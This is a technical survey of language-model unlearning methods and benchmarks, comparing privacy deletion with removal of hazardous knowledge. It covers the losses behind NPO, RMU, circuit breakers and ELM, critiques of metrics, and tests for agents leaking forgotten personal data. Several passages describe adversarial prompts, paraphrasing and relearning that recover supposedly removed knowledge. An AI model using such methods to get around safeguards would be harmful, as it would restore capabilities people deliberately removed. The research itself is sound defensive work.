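In an example from Li, Wang and colleagues, a model treated with NPO no longer produced the sentence it had memorised about an invented author, Hsiao Yun-Hwa, but when asked which language she writes in, it replied "She mainly writes in English." They count this as failed forgetting, though a model retrained without the data about her might well guess English too.

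NPO's shift of probability towards paraphrases has been called the squeezing effect and attributed to the fact that a model's probabilities must add up to one. A proposed remedy changes the loss so that it also lowers the probability of the model's own most confident tokens or, in a second version, of whole answers sampled from the model. This suits knowledge removal better than data removal because it deliberately suppresses outputs beyond the forget set.

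### SimNPO drops the original model

Fan and colleagues argue that r is the wrong yardstick, because an answer's probability relative to the original model does not show how well the model still remembers it. Their simplified version, SimNPO, replaces r with q, the answer's average probability per token (the geometric mean):

L_forget = (2/β) · average of log(1 + q^β)

Suppose the original model has memorised one answer, giving it a probability of 0.9 per token, and gives another only 0.02. NPO starts with a weight of 1 on both because r is 1 for every example before training, so its first steps are plain gradient ascent. If β is 1, the comparable factor in SimNPO is 2q/(q + 1), which is 0.95 for the memorised answer and 0.04 for the other. If both probabilities then fall tenfold, NPO's weight is 0.18 for each, although the memorised answer, at 0.09, is still more likely than the other was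 at the start. SimNPO's factors are 0.17 and 0.004.

Averaging over tokens also keeps an answer's length from distorting the comparison, since any long answer has a tiny total probability. This part of SimNPO comes from a similar simplification of DPO. Fan and colleagues built SimNPO to remove unwanted training data in general. They call the retrained model the gold standard, although the formula no longer uses a second model.

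### RMU changes what happens inside the model

All the losses so far act on the model's outputs. RMU, short for representation misdirection for unlearning, acts partway through. At each layer, a language model represents every token as a long list of numbers, its activations, which the next layer takes as input. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, chose one layer and set a target for its activations, h:

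L_forget = average of ‖h − c·u‖² over the tokens of the forget set

L_retain = average of ‖h − h₀‖² over the tokens of the retain set

The double bars denote the length of a vector, a list of numbers treated as an arrow, so each loss is a squared distance. The vector u has length 1 and a direction that Li and colleagues drew at random and then kept fixed, c is a number that makes it longer, and h₀ is the original model's activation for the same token. The total loss is L_forget + α · L_retain, where α has the same role as λ.

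Suppose each token had only two activations. The original model represents a token in a paper about viruses as (3, −1), which has a length of about 3.2. If u is (0.6, 0.8) and c is 10, the target is (6, 8), and the loss for that token starts at 9 + 81 = 90. Every token in the forget set has the same target, so training moves all their activations towards one distant point. Li and colleagues report that enlarging the activations in an early layer makes it hard for later layers to process them. The retain loss keeps the activations for ordinary text where they were. Li and colleagues needed to change only the chosen layer and the two before it, which saves memory on large models.

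Li and colleagues built RMU to remove hazardous knowledge, which they contrast with unlearning for copyright or privacy. They kept the WMDP questions out of training because they wanted a method that could generalise from a sample of papers to the whole domain. For the retain set, they had collected biology and computing texts close to the dangerous subjects. But RMU worked better with general Wikipedia text, because closely related texts tended to reteach the model what RMU was removing. RMU was also imprecise, removing knowledge of introductory virology and computer security.

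RMU does not aim to match a model retrained without the target data. Li and colleagues measure success by low WMDP scores and preserved general ability. A model that had never seen virology would process virology terms as it does other unfamiliar words, but RMU trains a model to send them all to one point. The Center for AI Safety, where several of RMU's developers worked, describes the method as removing the knowledge from the model altogether, whereas Ren and colleagues class it as suppression. The formula seems to support Ren and colleagues, since it requires only that later layers get useless input, not that the information disappears.

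Later variants show that developers can change both the length and the direction of the target. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes Adaptive RMU, in which the target's length depends on the length of the token's original activation instead of being the same for every token. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) reports that RMU still unlearned when the target was a vector that represents truthfulness instead of a random one, and that the model's answers to a separate set of questions also became more truthful.

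### Rerouting, ELM and two methods from 2026

Representation rerouting is the method behind the circuit breaking that O'Brien and colleagues tested. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) introduced it to stop models from producing harmful answers even when an attacker has got one started, and did not use a retrained model as a reference. Its forget loss is the cosine similarity between the new and original activations on harmful text, with negative values counted as zero. The loss therefore reaches its minimum, zero, once the activations are at right angles to the originals, and training stops pushing them further. NPO's loss also has a floor. Representation rerouting needs no chosen target for the activations. Its retain loss keeps other activations close to their original values, including those for existing refusals. When the researchers tried RMU's loss in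 place of the forget loss, the training did not converge.

ELM, from *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models* (2024), sets its training target by comparing the model's next-token probabilities under two prompts, one describing the writer as an expert on the dangerous subject and the other as a novice. Suppose a technical term has a probability of 0.30 ordinarily, 0.60 under the expert prompt and 0.10 under the novice prompt. The simplest version multiplies 0.30 by 0.10/0.60, which gives 0.05 before the probabilities are rescaled to add up to one. Fine-tuning then trains the model to match these adjusted predictions, with a retain loss and a third term for fluency that proved unnecessary for the largest models. An edited model wrote "Maybe alphaviruses are alpha dominant", which is wrong but readable, whereas a version with a random target produced nonsense. ELM doesn't retrain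 the model from scratch, but its target is a rough estimate of how an ignorant model would write, so it comes closer than RMU to the reference that Triantafillou and colleagues define for knowledge removal.

Zare Zade and colleagues also get a target from the model itself, but without prompts. They alter its attention, the mechanism that decides how much each token draws on each earlier one by turning scores into shares. If two earlier tokens score 4 and 1, their shares are 95% and 5%. Dividing the scores by 3 first flattens the shares to 73% and 27%. They flatten the attention this way in a copy of the model, then train the real model to imitate the copy on the forget set. This works because flattening harms the recall of facts much more than it harms grammar, which they found by comparing factual and grammatical words in TOFU's answers. Too much flattening produces gibberish, so the developer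 has to tune the divisor for each task.

Shkabrii and colleagues changed how RMU alters activations. They show that RMU's forget loss is the sum of two distances, one between the average activation and the target, and one between the individual activations and their average. Minimizing the second distance makes the activations of all the tokens collapse together. Their example is an invented author whose father was a florist and whose mother was a game developer. If both facts collapse to the same point, the model has to give the same answer when asked about either parent's job.

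Shkabrii and colleagues' own method, PINT, imposes a weaker condition than RMU. It minimises HSIC, a statistic that, with suitable settings, is zero exactly when two quantities are independent. Here the quantities are the model's last-layer activations and the next token. The activations can still differ from one another, as long as they carry no information about the next token of the forgotten text. After PINT, the model made the father an actor and the mother a professor of literature, much as a retrained model might. Shkabrii and colleagues prove that whenever RMU's forget loss in that layer is small, PINT's must be small too, so RMU's collapse is an extreme way of reaching the same independence.

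### Which methods crossed over, and when

Gradient ascent was the first of these methods to move from privacy to safety work. The year after Jang and colleagues used it for privacy, Yao and colleagues combined it with uninformed answers and a KL retain loss to remove harmful behaviour. In March 2024 Li and colleagues compared RMU with that combination, with selective synaptic dampening, which came from work on classifiers, and with SCRUB, from *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning*. All three did worse than RMU at removing hazardous knowledge while keeping the model's general abilities.

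NPO came from alignment research and was applied first to compliance and then to safety. Its developers mentioned biological weapons as a motive in 2024, but their only language-model tests used TOFU's invented authors. Later that year, Fan and colleagues also tested a variant, SimNPO, on WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge.

In 2025, Dorna and colleagues ran RMU, a method developed for AI safety, on the privacy benchmark TOFU. PINT, a later method by Shkabrii and colleagues, uses RMU's retain loss but moves it to the last layer. They cite the right to be forgotten when introducing PINT, and they also test it on hazardous knowledge. On some benchmarks, they aim for the score of a model retrained without the forget set. WMDP has no such model, so there they aim for 25%, the score from guessing.

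## What the main benchmarks measure

Shkabrii and colleagues needed two kinds of target because TOFU and MUSE come with a retrained reference model and WMDP does not. WMDP tests knowledge that models learned in pretraining, the long first stage of training on a huge collection of text. RWKU, a benchmark about famous people, also tests knowledge from pretraining and has no reference model.

### TOFU

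*TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) measures how close unlearning comes to producing a model that never learned the data. OpenAI's language model GPT-4 wrote the benchmark's 200 author profiles (*Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs*, 2024). Researchers fine-tune a model on all 4,000 question-and-answer pairs about these authors, then try to make it forget 1%, 5% or 10% of them, or 40, 200 or 400 questions.

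One question asks what Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti's parents, the florist and game developer mentioned earlier, do for a living. When Shkabrii and colleagues asked a model trained only on the other authors, it answered that the father was a well-respected doctor and the mother a distinguished military officer.

TOFU's main measure, forget quality, depends on the probabilities that the model gives to ready-made answers, whatever it would write itself. For each question in the forget set, the researcher calculates a truth ratio, after adjusting the probabilities for the length of each answer:

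truth ratio = average probability of several wrong answers / probability of the right answer

A model that remembers the florist might give the right answer 0.6 and the wrong ones 0.06 on average, a ratio of 0.1. A model that knows nothing about the family might give them all 0.2, a ratio of 1. (Yoon and colleagues describe the ratio the other way up, which makes no difference to the next step.)

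The researcher then uses a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare the unlearned model's ratios with the retrained model's. The test finds the largest gap between the two models in the share of ratios that fall below the same value. If 60% of the unlearned model's ratios fall below 0.5 and only 20% of the retrained model's do, the gap at 0.5 is 40 percentage points. Forget quality is the probability of a largest gap at least as big as the one observed if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. It is near 1 when the two sets are similar and near 0 when they clearly differ.

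Forget quality depends heavily on the number of questions. If the largest gap is 10 points, forget quality is about 0.99 with 40 questions but about 0.04 with 400. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) reports a forget quality of 0.99 for forgetting 1% of the authors. The same score for forgetting 10% of the authors would be much stronger evidence.

TOFU also scores what the model kept, combining nine results on the remaining invented authors, real authors and general facts. Shkabrii and colleagues noticed that two methods, NPO and UNDIAL, scored higher than the original model. Both methods fine-tune on retain-set answers that also appear in the test.

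### MUSE

*MUSE* has two forget sets, one of BBC news articles and one of four Harry Potter books, and uses six criteria. A data owner would want the model not to reproduce the text word for word, answer questions about its content, or reveal that the text was in its training data. The company running the model would want it to keep its other knowledge, and would want the method to still work when the forget set is large (scalability) or when requests arrive one after another (sustainability).

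To check for copied wording, testers give the model the start of a passage and compare its continuation with the original. To test its knowledge of facts, they ask it questions that GPT-4 wrote from excerpts. GPT-4 was instructed to avoid questions a person could answer from common knowledge and to copy a short answer exactly from the excerpt. For example, if an article reported that a town council voted 14 to 9 to close its swimming pool, the question might be how many councillors voted for closure, and the answer "14".

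Testers score both with ROUGE-L, which measures overlap between two texts. It finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in the model's output and the right answer, even if other words come in between. One common version divides the length of that sequence by the number of words in the right answer. A lower score is better. On the leakage score, which uses the retrained reference, a model can fail by fitting the forgotten passages either too well or too badly.

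### WMDP and RWKU

WMDP has 1,273 questions on biology, 1,987 on computer security and 408 on chemistry, each with four options. A mild, invented example would show a few lines of code and ask which of four lines lets an attacker write past the end of a block of memory. Li and colleagues intended the questions as a proxy for hazardous knowledge and filtered out sensitive information, so a model could fail every question and still contain details too dangerous to publish.

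*Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) follows the usual procedure. It starts from an existing model, uses WMDP's papers and documents as the forget set and Wikipedia text as the retain set, and then measures accuracy on WMDP and on MMLU, a general knowledge test. Many researchers leave chemistry out, and the OpenUnlearning package has WMDP documents only for biology and computer security.

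A WMDP score is easier to read after allowing for guesses. If a model knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses the rest, then

accuracy = k + (1 − k)/4

The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that Shkabrii and colleagues tested scored 53.0% on the computer security questions, which corresponds to knowing 37% of the answers. If its score fell to 40%, that would correspond to knowing 20% of them, a loss of nearly half of what it knew. These estimates ignore partial knowledge, such as being able to rule out one option.

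*RWKU* (2024) covers 200 famous people from Wikipedia and includes only questions that widely used open models could already answer. It tests forgetting with 3,268 sentences to complete, 2,879 plain questions and 6,984 adversarial prompts, which try to draw out information the model no longer gives when asked directly. Another 11,379 prompts cover neighbouring facts that the model should keep. If the target were Stephen King, a tester might ask where he was born to check forgetting, and who directed the film of *The Shining* to check that a neighbouring fact remains. According to *Towards Robust Knowledge Unlearning* (2024), testers score the answers with ROUGE-L and add membership inference and checks of reasoning, truthfulness, factual accuracy and fluency.

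| Benchmark | Purpose | Where the knowledge came from | Reference | Format | What a perfect score would show |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU | Deleting personal data | Fine-tuning on invented authors | Model fine-tuned without the forgotten authors | Probabilities of ready-made answers | On these questions, nobody can tell the model from the reference |
| MUSE | Deleting copyrighted or private text | Fine-tuning on news articles or novels | Retrained model for leakage; otherwise lower is better | Passages to continue, short questions, membership inference | The model neither repeats the text nor answers these questions, and leaks no more than the reference |
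| WMDP | Preventing misuse | Pretraining | None; guessing scores 25% | Four-option questions | The model does no better than guessing on these questions |
| RWKU | Removing knowledge of real people | Pretraining | None | Sentences to complete, questions, adversarial prompts | The model withholds these facts under these prompts and keeps the neighbouring ones |

### Recent facts may be easier to remove

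A TOFU fact enters the model at the very end of training, from a handful of questions. A fact about a common virus reaches it through many documents, in different words, over a whole pretraining run, and later learning builds on it. An algorithm that roughly undoes the last small change to the parameters could therefore do well on TOFU and badly on WMDP. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, make a similar point: removing a shallowly learned forget set may need little change to the parameters, while removing a concept spread through the model may need much more. (This is Peter Triantafillou. Eleni Triantafillou co-wrote the position paper on "untraining".)

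Benchmarks that use fine-tuned models also leave out the hardest deletion requests, which are for data used in pretraining. A company that had fine-tuned a model on its customers' records could remove one customer's data from the model with little computing, by going back to the copy from before that training and repeating it without those records.

Comparing compliance with safety is also difficult because the benchmarks differ both in purpose and in when the model learned the material. Dorna and colleagues list five benchmarks whose creators insert the knowledge by fine-tuning (TOFU, MUSE, PISTOL, LUME and KnowUndo), all of which concern particular data, mostly private or copyrighted. WMDP, a safety benchmark, starts from an ordinary pretrained model. If an algorithm does well on TOFU and badly on WMDP, either difference could be the cause. RWKU and Eldan and Russinovich's Harry Potter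 test help a little, since they target people and books that models learned about in pretraining, but neither has a reference model retrained without that material.

### When a lower score is worse

The two answers about Al-Kuwaiti's parents show a problem with ROUGE-L. The correct answer has 14 words. The retrained model's answer, which mentions a doctor and a military officer, contains 11 of them in the same order, because both sentences name the author and give his parents' occupations. The retrained model therefore scores high even though it was never trained on facts about the family, while a model that replies "I don't know" scores zero. Treating the lowest score as the best favors the refusal, although the retrained model is supposed to be the standard.

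Dorna and colleagues scored models on a combined scale where 1 means no trace of the forgotten authors. Even a model retrained without those authors' data scored only 0.31. Gradient difference, an unlearning method, scored 0.97, but its privacy score was close to zero because the resulting model behaved so unlike one that had never seen the data.

The objection has less force when the goal is to prevent misuse. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models still answered 34% to 35% of the multiple-choice biology questions correctly, so an algorithm that reaches 25% lowers the score further than filtering did. A developer worried about weapons has no reason to mind, provided the model is still useful for other things. Only scores well below 25% are suspicious, as in the invented virology example.

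### What the critics found

Thaker and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress*, attacked several algorithms to show that features common to many benchmarks can make progress look better than it is. They did not aim to discredit any one algorithm or benchmark, and they concede that a comprehensive benchmark is extremely hard to develop. Ataee and Triantafillou cite them for the point that questions about forgotten and retained material may depend on each other. TOFU's questions, for example, cover one author at a time, but a user could ask about a forgotten author and a retained one in the same sentence. According to Yoon and colleagues, simple changes such as mixing questions in this way, paraphrasing or translating often bring back supposedly forgotten content.

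Yoon and colleagues also reviewed each of the four benchmarks. TOFU's forget quality and MUSE's leakage score compare the model with a retrained one, as the paper's definition of unlearning requires. MUSE's other two forgetting scores reward low overlap with the right answer. The paper treats RWKU as a test of how robustly a method suppresses knowledge, and WMDP as a test of whether it lowers performance in a subject. Some later users of TOFU have dropped the retrained model and counted failures to give the right answer instead. This scoring favors methods that block answers, so a method can be rated better at unlearning because it blocks answers more reliably.

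As applied to WMDP, this criticism is mostly an objection to the word "unlearning". It is more serious for compliance work, where the standard is supposed to be a model retrained without the data to be forgotten.

### Testing the measures themselves

Dorna and colleagues tested 12 measures of forgetting on models known to have or lack certain facts. They trained 30 small models on the facts about 20 TOFU authors, in various forms such as biographies and paraphrased questions, and 30 more on similar material without those facts. They call a measure faithful if it gives higher scores to the models that have the knowledge. They report this as the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen model with the knowledge scores higher than a randomly chosen one without it. A perfect measure has an AUC of 1, while 0.5 is no better than chance.

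They also tested whether a measure's results still hold after an unlearned model is changed. They took about 400 models unlearned by various methods and discarded any that had lost more than 20% of their general ability or that did not count as unlearned under the measure. Then they stored the parameters at lower precision, or trained the models on the forgotten material again. To score the second test, they gave the same training to a model that had been retrained from scratch without the material, and divided the rise in its score by the rise in the unlearned model's score, with 1 as the maximum. If the retrained model gains 0.2 and the unlearned model gains 0.4, the result is 0.5. A low result means that the unlearned model could quickly recover facts that had been scored as forgotten.

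| Measure | What it captures | Faithfulness | Lower precision | Relearning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | How little of the answer the model needs before it can finish the rest | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Exact memorisation | Share of the answer's tokens that the model predicts correctly | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| Truth ratio | Wrong answers against the right one | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
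| Paraphrased probability | Probability of a reworded right answer | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| ROUGE | Overlap with the right answer | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| Membership inference (loss) | How closely the model fits the text | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.66 |

Extraction strength did best overall. A model that can complete a 20-token answer from its first five tokens has an extraction strength of 0.75. ROUGE, probably the most familiar measure on the list, often failed to separate models with knowledge of the facts from models without it. The membership test separated them well but was unreliable after Dorna and colleagues compressed the model, and they warn against relying on such tests alone. The overall score is the harmonic mean of faithfulness and robustness, which stays low if either is low. Otherwise, a measure that always gave the same number would look good because nothing could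 change its result.

The test covered only models with one billion parameters and facts about TOFU's invented authors. Extraction strength also requires a particular text for the model to complete. That suits a patient record or a page of a novel, but knowledge of virology can be expressed in many ways, so extraction strength may not be the best measure for hazardous knowledge.

### Changes inside the model

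Ataee and Triantafillou examine the model's parameters instead of its answers. They estimate how sensitive the model's error on a set of texts is to each parameter, before and after unlearning, and report the size of the change as a percentage of the original. If a model had only two parameters and their sensitivities went from (3, 4) to (3, 3), the change would have length 1 against an original length of 5, or 20%. They do this for the forget set, for related material the model should keep, and for general Wikipedia text. If all three figures are below 1.5%, they classify the update as having done essentially nothing.

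Most of the figures were close to zero on TOFU and MUSE's news articles, but the results on WMDP were different. Of the 12 methods tested there on an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, three had almost no effect. RMU changed the model's handling of the forget set (7.1%) slightly more than its handling of related material (6.0%), and barely affected its handling of general text. Four methods changed the handling of related material at least as much as that of the forget set. The most extreme of these was DPO, at 17.8% for related material and 7.6% for the forget set. The other four greatly changed the handling of general text.

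A figure near zero can indicate success or failure. If the aim is to remove a few fine-tuned examples, a tiny change may be enough, as Ataee and Triantafillou say, but a failed attempt to remove a whole concept would also produce a tiny change. On WMDP, the accuracy scores show that the three methods that changed almost nothing failed, since the model still answered about as well as before. On TOFU, a tester would also have to look at the answers.

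The contrast gives some support to the suspicion that TOFU sets an easier task, or at least a different one. Fine-tuning cannot be the whole explanation, though, because MUSE also adds its Harry Potter books by fine-tuning, and the changes there were large. NPO, for instance, produced a change of 13.3% on the forget set and 0.03% on related material. Ataee and Triantafillou suggest that the books form a coherent subject, the characters and plot of one fictional world, which would put them between TOFU's scattered facts and WMDP's broad fields.

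This method can't be checked against a ground truth, because nobody knows where a model stores a piece of knowledge. Its results also didn't match the models' behaviour. Across the 12 unlearning methods, the gap between how much the target and related material changed inside the model had almost no correlation (−0.13) with the corresponding gap in accuracy. The paper recommends the method for spotting models that need further testing.

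### When the model is part of an agent

Companies increasingly run models as agents, which work through a task in steps and call tools such as a search engine or a database. *K-Bench* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent still reveals details of people it was meant to forget. It uses 5,000 invented people, each with a date of birth, an address, an occupation and an employer, and the agent is meant to forget 1,000 of them. The benchmark counts a leak if the secret appears in the agent's reasoning, its requests to tools, the tools' replies, the passages it retrieves, its final answer, or a summary requested afterwards.

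Yu and colleagues put a secret in only one place in each experiment. When that place was the prompt, a document store or a database, an agent running Llama 3.1 revealed the secret on 22% to 86% of questions, while tests modelled on TOFU and MUSE found nothing. The tests missed it because they examine the model's weights, and the secret was never there. No method that edits weights could have removed it either. A good TOFU score therefore doesn't prove to an auditor that a company has honoured an erasure request, since the record may also be in its database.

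One method filters secrets out of the agent's reasoning. When the secrets were in a database, it cut the leak rate in the final answer from 83% to 46%. The overall leak rate stayed at about 86% because the true details still appeared in the database's replies.

The comparison is fairer when the secret is in the weights, where the older tests did detect it. But reading only the agent's final answers would have revealed the secret on 15% of questions, compared with 68% after also asking for a summary. Part of that gap arises because the 15% figure counts agents that broke down before answering as revealing nothing. Excluding them raises it to 24%. Yu and colleagues also ran 20 published methods that edit weights, and none demonstrably removed the secret.

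The claim that a model which refuses to answer gets a high forget quality on TOFU is doubtful. It would make sense if the metric counted wrong answers, but forget quality depends on the probabilities the model gives to fixed answers. Training a model to refuse doesn't necessarily make those probabilities match those of a model retrained without the forgotten data.

### A benchmark for both purposes

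A benchmark for both compliance and safety would need to test knowledge for which researchers know every source in the training data. They could write several thousand documents about an invented branch of science, mix them into the pretraining data of a small model, and give the unlearning algorithm only a few hundred of them. A model trained without those few hundred documents would be the reference for data removal, and a model trained without any of them would be the reference for knowledge removal. Because the science is fictional, researchers could publish difficult questions about it without helping anyone build a weapon.

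A benchmark for both legal compliance and AI safety would need two scores, which should not be averaged. For deletion requests, the score would measure how far the unlearned model is from one trained on the same data without the listed documents. For misuse, it would measure how much of the removed scientific knowledge an attacker could recover with stated resources.

Both scores need questions about neighbouring knowledge. MMLU is too general to reveal damage to specific knowledge. bioS, a test by Shkabrii and colleagues, shows this kind of damage. They taught a model the occupations and university subjects of 1,024 invented people, then tried to make it forget the occupations of 256 of them while keeping their subjects. RMU removed the occupations, but accuracy on the subjects fell from 99% to 19%. The questions should also come in several forms, because the filtered models in O'Brien and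 colleagues' study kept far more of their advantage over guessing when they could see the answer options than when they could not.

A model that gives no answers because it is broken should not get credit for forgetting. Yu and colleagues therefore multiply three scores, for how well the agent forgets, how well it retains what it should still know, and how often it still completes its task. The overall score is zero if any of the three is zero.

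Benchmark results also depend on how each method's settings are chosen. Dorna and colleagues found that the order of methods changed greatly with the way they were ranked. They chose each method's settings without looking at the privacy scores, because a developer outside a benchmark has neither a retrained model nor suitable unseen data to compare with. Shkabrii and colleagues ran about 2,400 settings and compared how much utility each method kept at every level of forgetting. This is fairer than comparing one saved model per method, but it took about 2,000 GPU-hours.

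The main obstacle is that each reference model would need its own pretraining run, so a benchmark like this is practical only for small models. Meanwhile, a researcher could use unlearning to remove biology knowledge from O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model and compare the result with a filtered one. That would give WMDP a reference for knowledge removal, though not for deletion.

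## How the same methods score in each setting

Dorna and colleagues ranked methods only on TOFU, so several papers are needed to check whether the best methods for personal records are also the best for hazardous knowledge. Fan and colleagues ran NPO and SimNPO on TOFU, MUSE and WMDP, and added RMU on WMDP. Batorski and Swoboda (2026), in *EvoMU*, report results for gradient difference, NPO and SimNPO on all three benchmarks, and for RMU on TOFU. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset*, ran RMU on WMDP and on questions about Harry Potter.

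### Four methods on three benchmarks

Each pair of numbers below gives how much of the target remains, then how much ability the model kept, both out of 100. For TOFU, these are the average probability of the right answer about a forgotten author and the benchmark's combined ability score. For MUSE, they are scores on questions about the forgotten and the retained texts. For WMDP, they are accuracy on the biology questions and on MMLU, and guessing scores 25 on either. Where a retrained model exists, its pair is the ideal. A dash means no result.

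| Test | Model | Source and tuning | Original | Retrained | Gradient difference | NPO | SimNPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU, 5% of authors | Llama 2, 7B | Fan and colleagues; searched settings for NPO and SimNPO | 99 / 62 | 15 / 62 | 0 / 56 | 6 / 57 | 3 / 58 | – |
| TOFU, 10% of authors | Llama 3.2, 1B | Batorski and Swoboda; extra search for SimNPO | 88 / 60 | 12 / 59 | 65 / 59 | 29 / 57 | 6 / 56 | 61 / 57 |
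| MUSE, news | Llama 2, 7B | Fan and colleagues; searched settings for SimNPO only | 63 / 54 | 33 / 54 | 31 / 28 | 57 / 38 | 45 / 40 | – |
| MUSE, books | ICLM, 7B | Fan and colleagues; searched settings for SimNPO only | 58 / 67 | 29 / 75 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 24 | 0 / 48 | – |
| WMDP, biology | Zephyr, 7B | Fan and colleagues; searched settings for NPO and SimNPO | 65 / 59 | – | – | 26 / 44 | 26 / 48 | 32 / 57 |
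| WMDP, biology | Llama 3, 8B | Batorski and Swoboda; followed Fan and colleagues' test procedure | 73 / 65 | – | 27 / 26 | 27 / 51 | 25 / 44 | – |
| WMDP, biology | Llama 3, 8B | Zhu and colleagues; 18 combinations of settings | 71 / 64 | – | – | – | – | 28 / 60–64 |

Gradient difference did badly in all three settings. On the 5% TOFU test, it removed the answers, but its forget quality was below 0.00000001, so a tester could easily tell the model from the retrained one. On MUSE's books, it wiped out knowledge the model was supposed to keep. On WMDP, it cut MMLU accuracy to 26%, about the same as guessing.

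SimNPO's results show why a good TOFU score is a poor guide to safety work. It had the best forget quality on TOFU, at 0.99 against NPO's 0.79 when forgetting 5% of the authors. On WMDP it also reduced biology accuracy to the level of random guessing, but it did a lot of damage to general knowledge, with MMLU accuracy on Llama 3 falling from 65% to 44%. After the correction for guessing used earlier, the share of MMLU questions the model could answer fell from about 53% to about 25%.

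RMU removed slightly less biology knowledge but did much less damage. It lowered Zephyr's MMLU score by two points and Llama 3's by at most about four. (Zhu and colleagues report 60% for Llama 3, but their overall score implies about 64%, which would mean no loss.) A developer who chose a method by its TOFU score would therefore pick SimNPO and get a far less useful model than RMU would have left.

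Fan and colleagues attribute the difference to RMU changing only three layers, while NPO and SimNPO update the whole model. They also concede that loss functions like theirs, which push the model away from its trained state, inevitably reduce some of the model's ability, and that this is especially clear when the aim is to remove a capability.

The results on copyrighted text are mixed. SimNPO preserved more of the model's ability than NPO on both MUSE collections. On the news articles, NPO cut word-for-word copying from 58 to 3, well below the retrained model's 21, but the model's score for knowing the facts in them fell only from 63 to 57. SimNPO removed somewhat more of the facts, though it still left more than retraining would have. On the leakage score, where zero is ideal, NPO scored 109 and SimNPO 73, both far from the retrained model.

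### Uneven tuning

Readers can compare pairs along a row but not down a column, because the models and measures change between rows. Even within a row, researchers rarely put equal effort into each method. For MUSE, Fan and colleagues tuned three of SimNPO's settings and kept its best training epoch, but used the benchmark's settings for the competing methods. Batorski and Swoboda tried 65 losses of their own for each benchmark. Their MUSE figures for the competing methods are identical to Fan and colleagues', so those figures aren't a second test.

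In the only case where two groups tested NPO and SimNPO on the same hazardous subject, they ranked the two differently, which shows that the order of closely matched methods can mean little. Fan and colleagues, who developed SimNPO, found that it kept four more points of MMLU than NPO. Batorski and Swoboda, who used a different model, found that it kept seven fewer.

Dorna and colleagues gave eight methods equal effort, up to 27 trials each, on a one-billion-parameter Llama model that had to forget 10% of TOFU's authors. Their overall score is the harmonic mean of the scores for forgetting, privacy (how closely the model matches a retrained one under membership inference) and ability.

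| Method | Forgetting | Privacy | Ability | Overall | Overall without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| UNDIAL (imitates the old model with the target words marked down) | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| AltPO (trains in plausible false answers) | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.76 |
| "I don't know", ordinary training | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.93 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
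| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| "I don't know", preference training | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.14 | 0.71 |
| Gradient difference | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 | 0.87 |
| Retrained model | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.47 (calculated) |

SimNPO came first, only 0.01 ahead of RMU in second. Without the privacy score, gradient difference rises from last to first and SimNPO drops to sixth. The retrained model would score about 0.47 on this second ranking, below six of the eight methods, so methods can rank higher by forgetting more than the ideal model does.

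Dorna and colleagues point out that researchers have not agreed which measures to use for choosing a method's settings and which for judging the result, and they leave the right procedure to later work. They chose settings without the privacy scores, which favours versions that forget too much, and then ranked the chosen versions partly on privacy, which penalises forgetting too much. A gentler version of NPO might have ranked higher.

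Neither ranking predicts the results on WMDP. SimNPO ranks above RMU when privacy is included, but it did much more damage than RMU on WMDP. Gradient difference ranks first when privacy is left out, but it ruined the model on WMDP.

Batorski and Swoboda tested the same small Llama model on the same 10% of authors and got very different results. Their gradient difference model still gave the right answers a probability of 65%, down from 88%, while Dorna and colleagues' version had forgotten almost everything. Batorski and Swoboda's RMU model forgot little and kept nearly all its ability, the reverse of what Dorna and colleagues found. Any of these methods can forget a lot or a little depending on its settings, so a table with one saved model per method partly reflects where each group chose to stop.

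### From pathogens to Harry Potter

Zhu and colleagues ran three methods from safety work (RMU, representation rerouting and ELM) on WMDP's biology and computer security questions and on multiple-choice questions about the Harry Potter novels. They tuned each method's settings for each target, on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, and averaged the best three results.

The score is half the percentage fall in accuracy on the target, plus half the average percentage change on three general tests: MMLU, school mathematics problems and trivia questions. If accuracy on the target falls by 50% and the general test average falls by 4%, the score is 25 − 2 = 23. A method that reduced Mistral's accuracy on the target to chance without changing its general test results would score about 33 on Harry Potter but 20 on computer security, because Mistral was less accurate on computer security to begin with. Scores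 are therefore comparable only within a row.

Zhu and colleagues mainly wanted to replace forget sets collected by experts. Given only the name of a subject, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini listed subtopics, wrote bullet points for readers from primary school to PhD level, and turned them into 4,000 short textbook chapters. The team used the 20,000 longest sentences. Below, the first number is the score with this textbook-style text, and the second is the score with collected text (WMDP's own documents or excerpts from the novels).

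| Target | Model | RMU | Representation rerouting | ELM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Mistral | 22.4 / 24.5 | 21.5 / 29.4 | 13.5 / 18.8 |
| Biology | Llama 3 | 15.5 / 28.4 | 21.4 / 26.3 | 12.6 / 7.4 |
| Computer security | Mistral | 19.5 / 19.7 | 20.3 / 2.0 | 14.7 / 13.9 |
| Computer security | Llama 3 | 17.3 / 18.1 | 22.6 / 22.9 | 9.8 / 13.5 |
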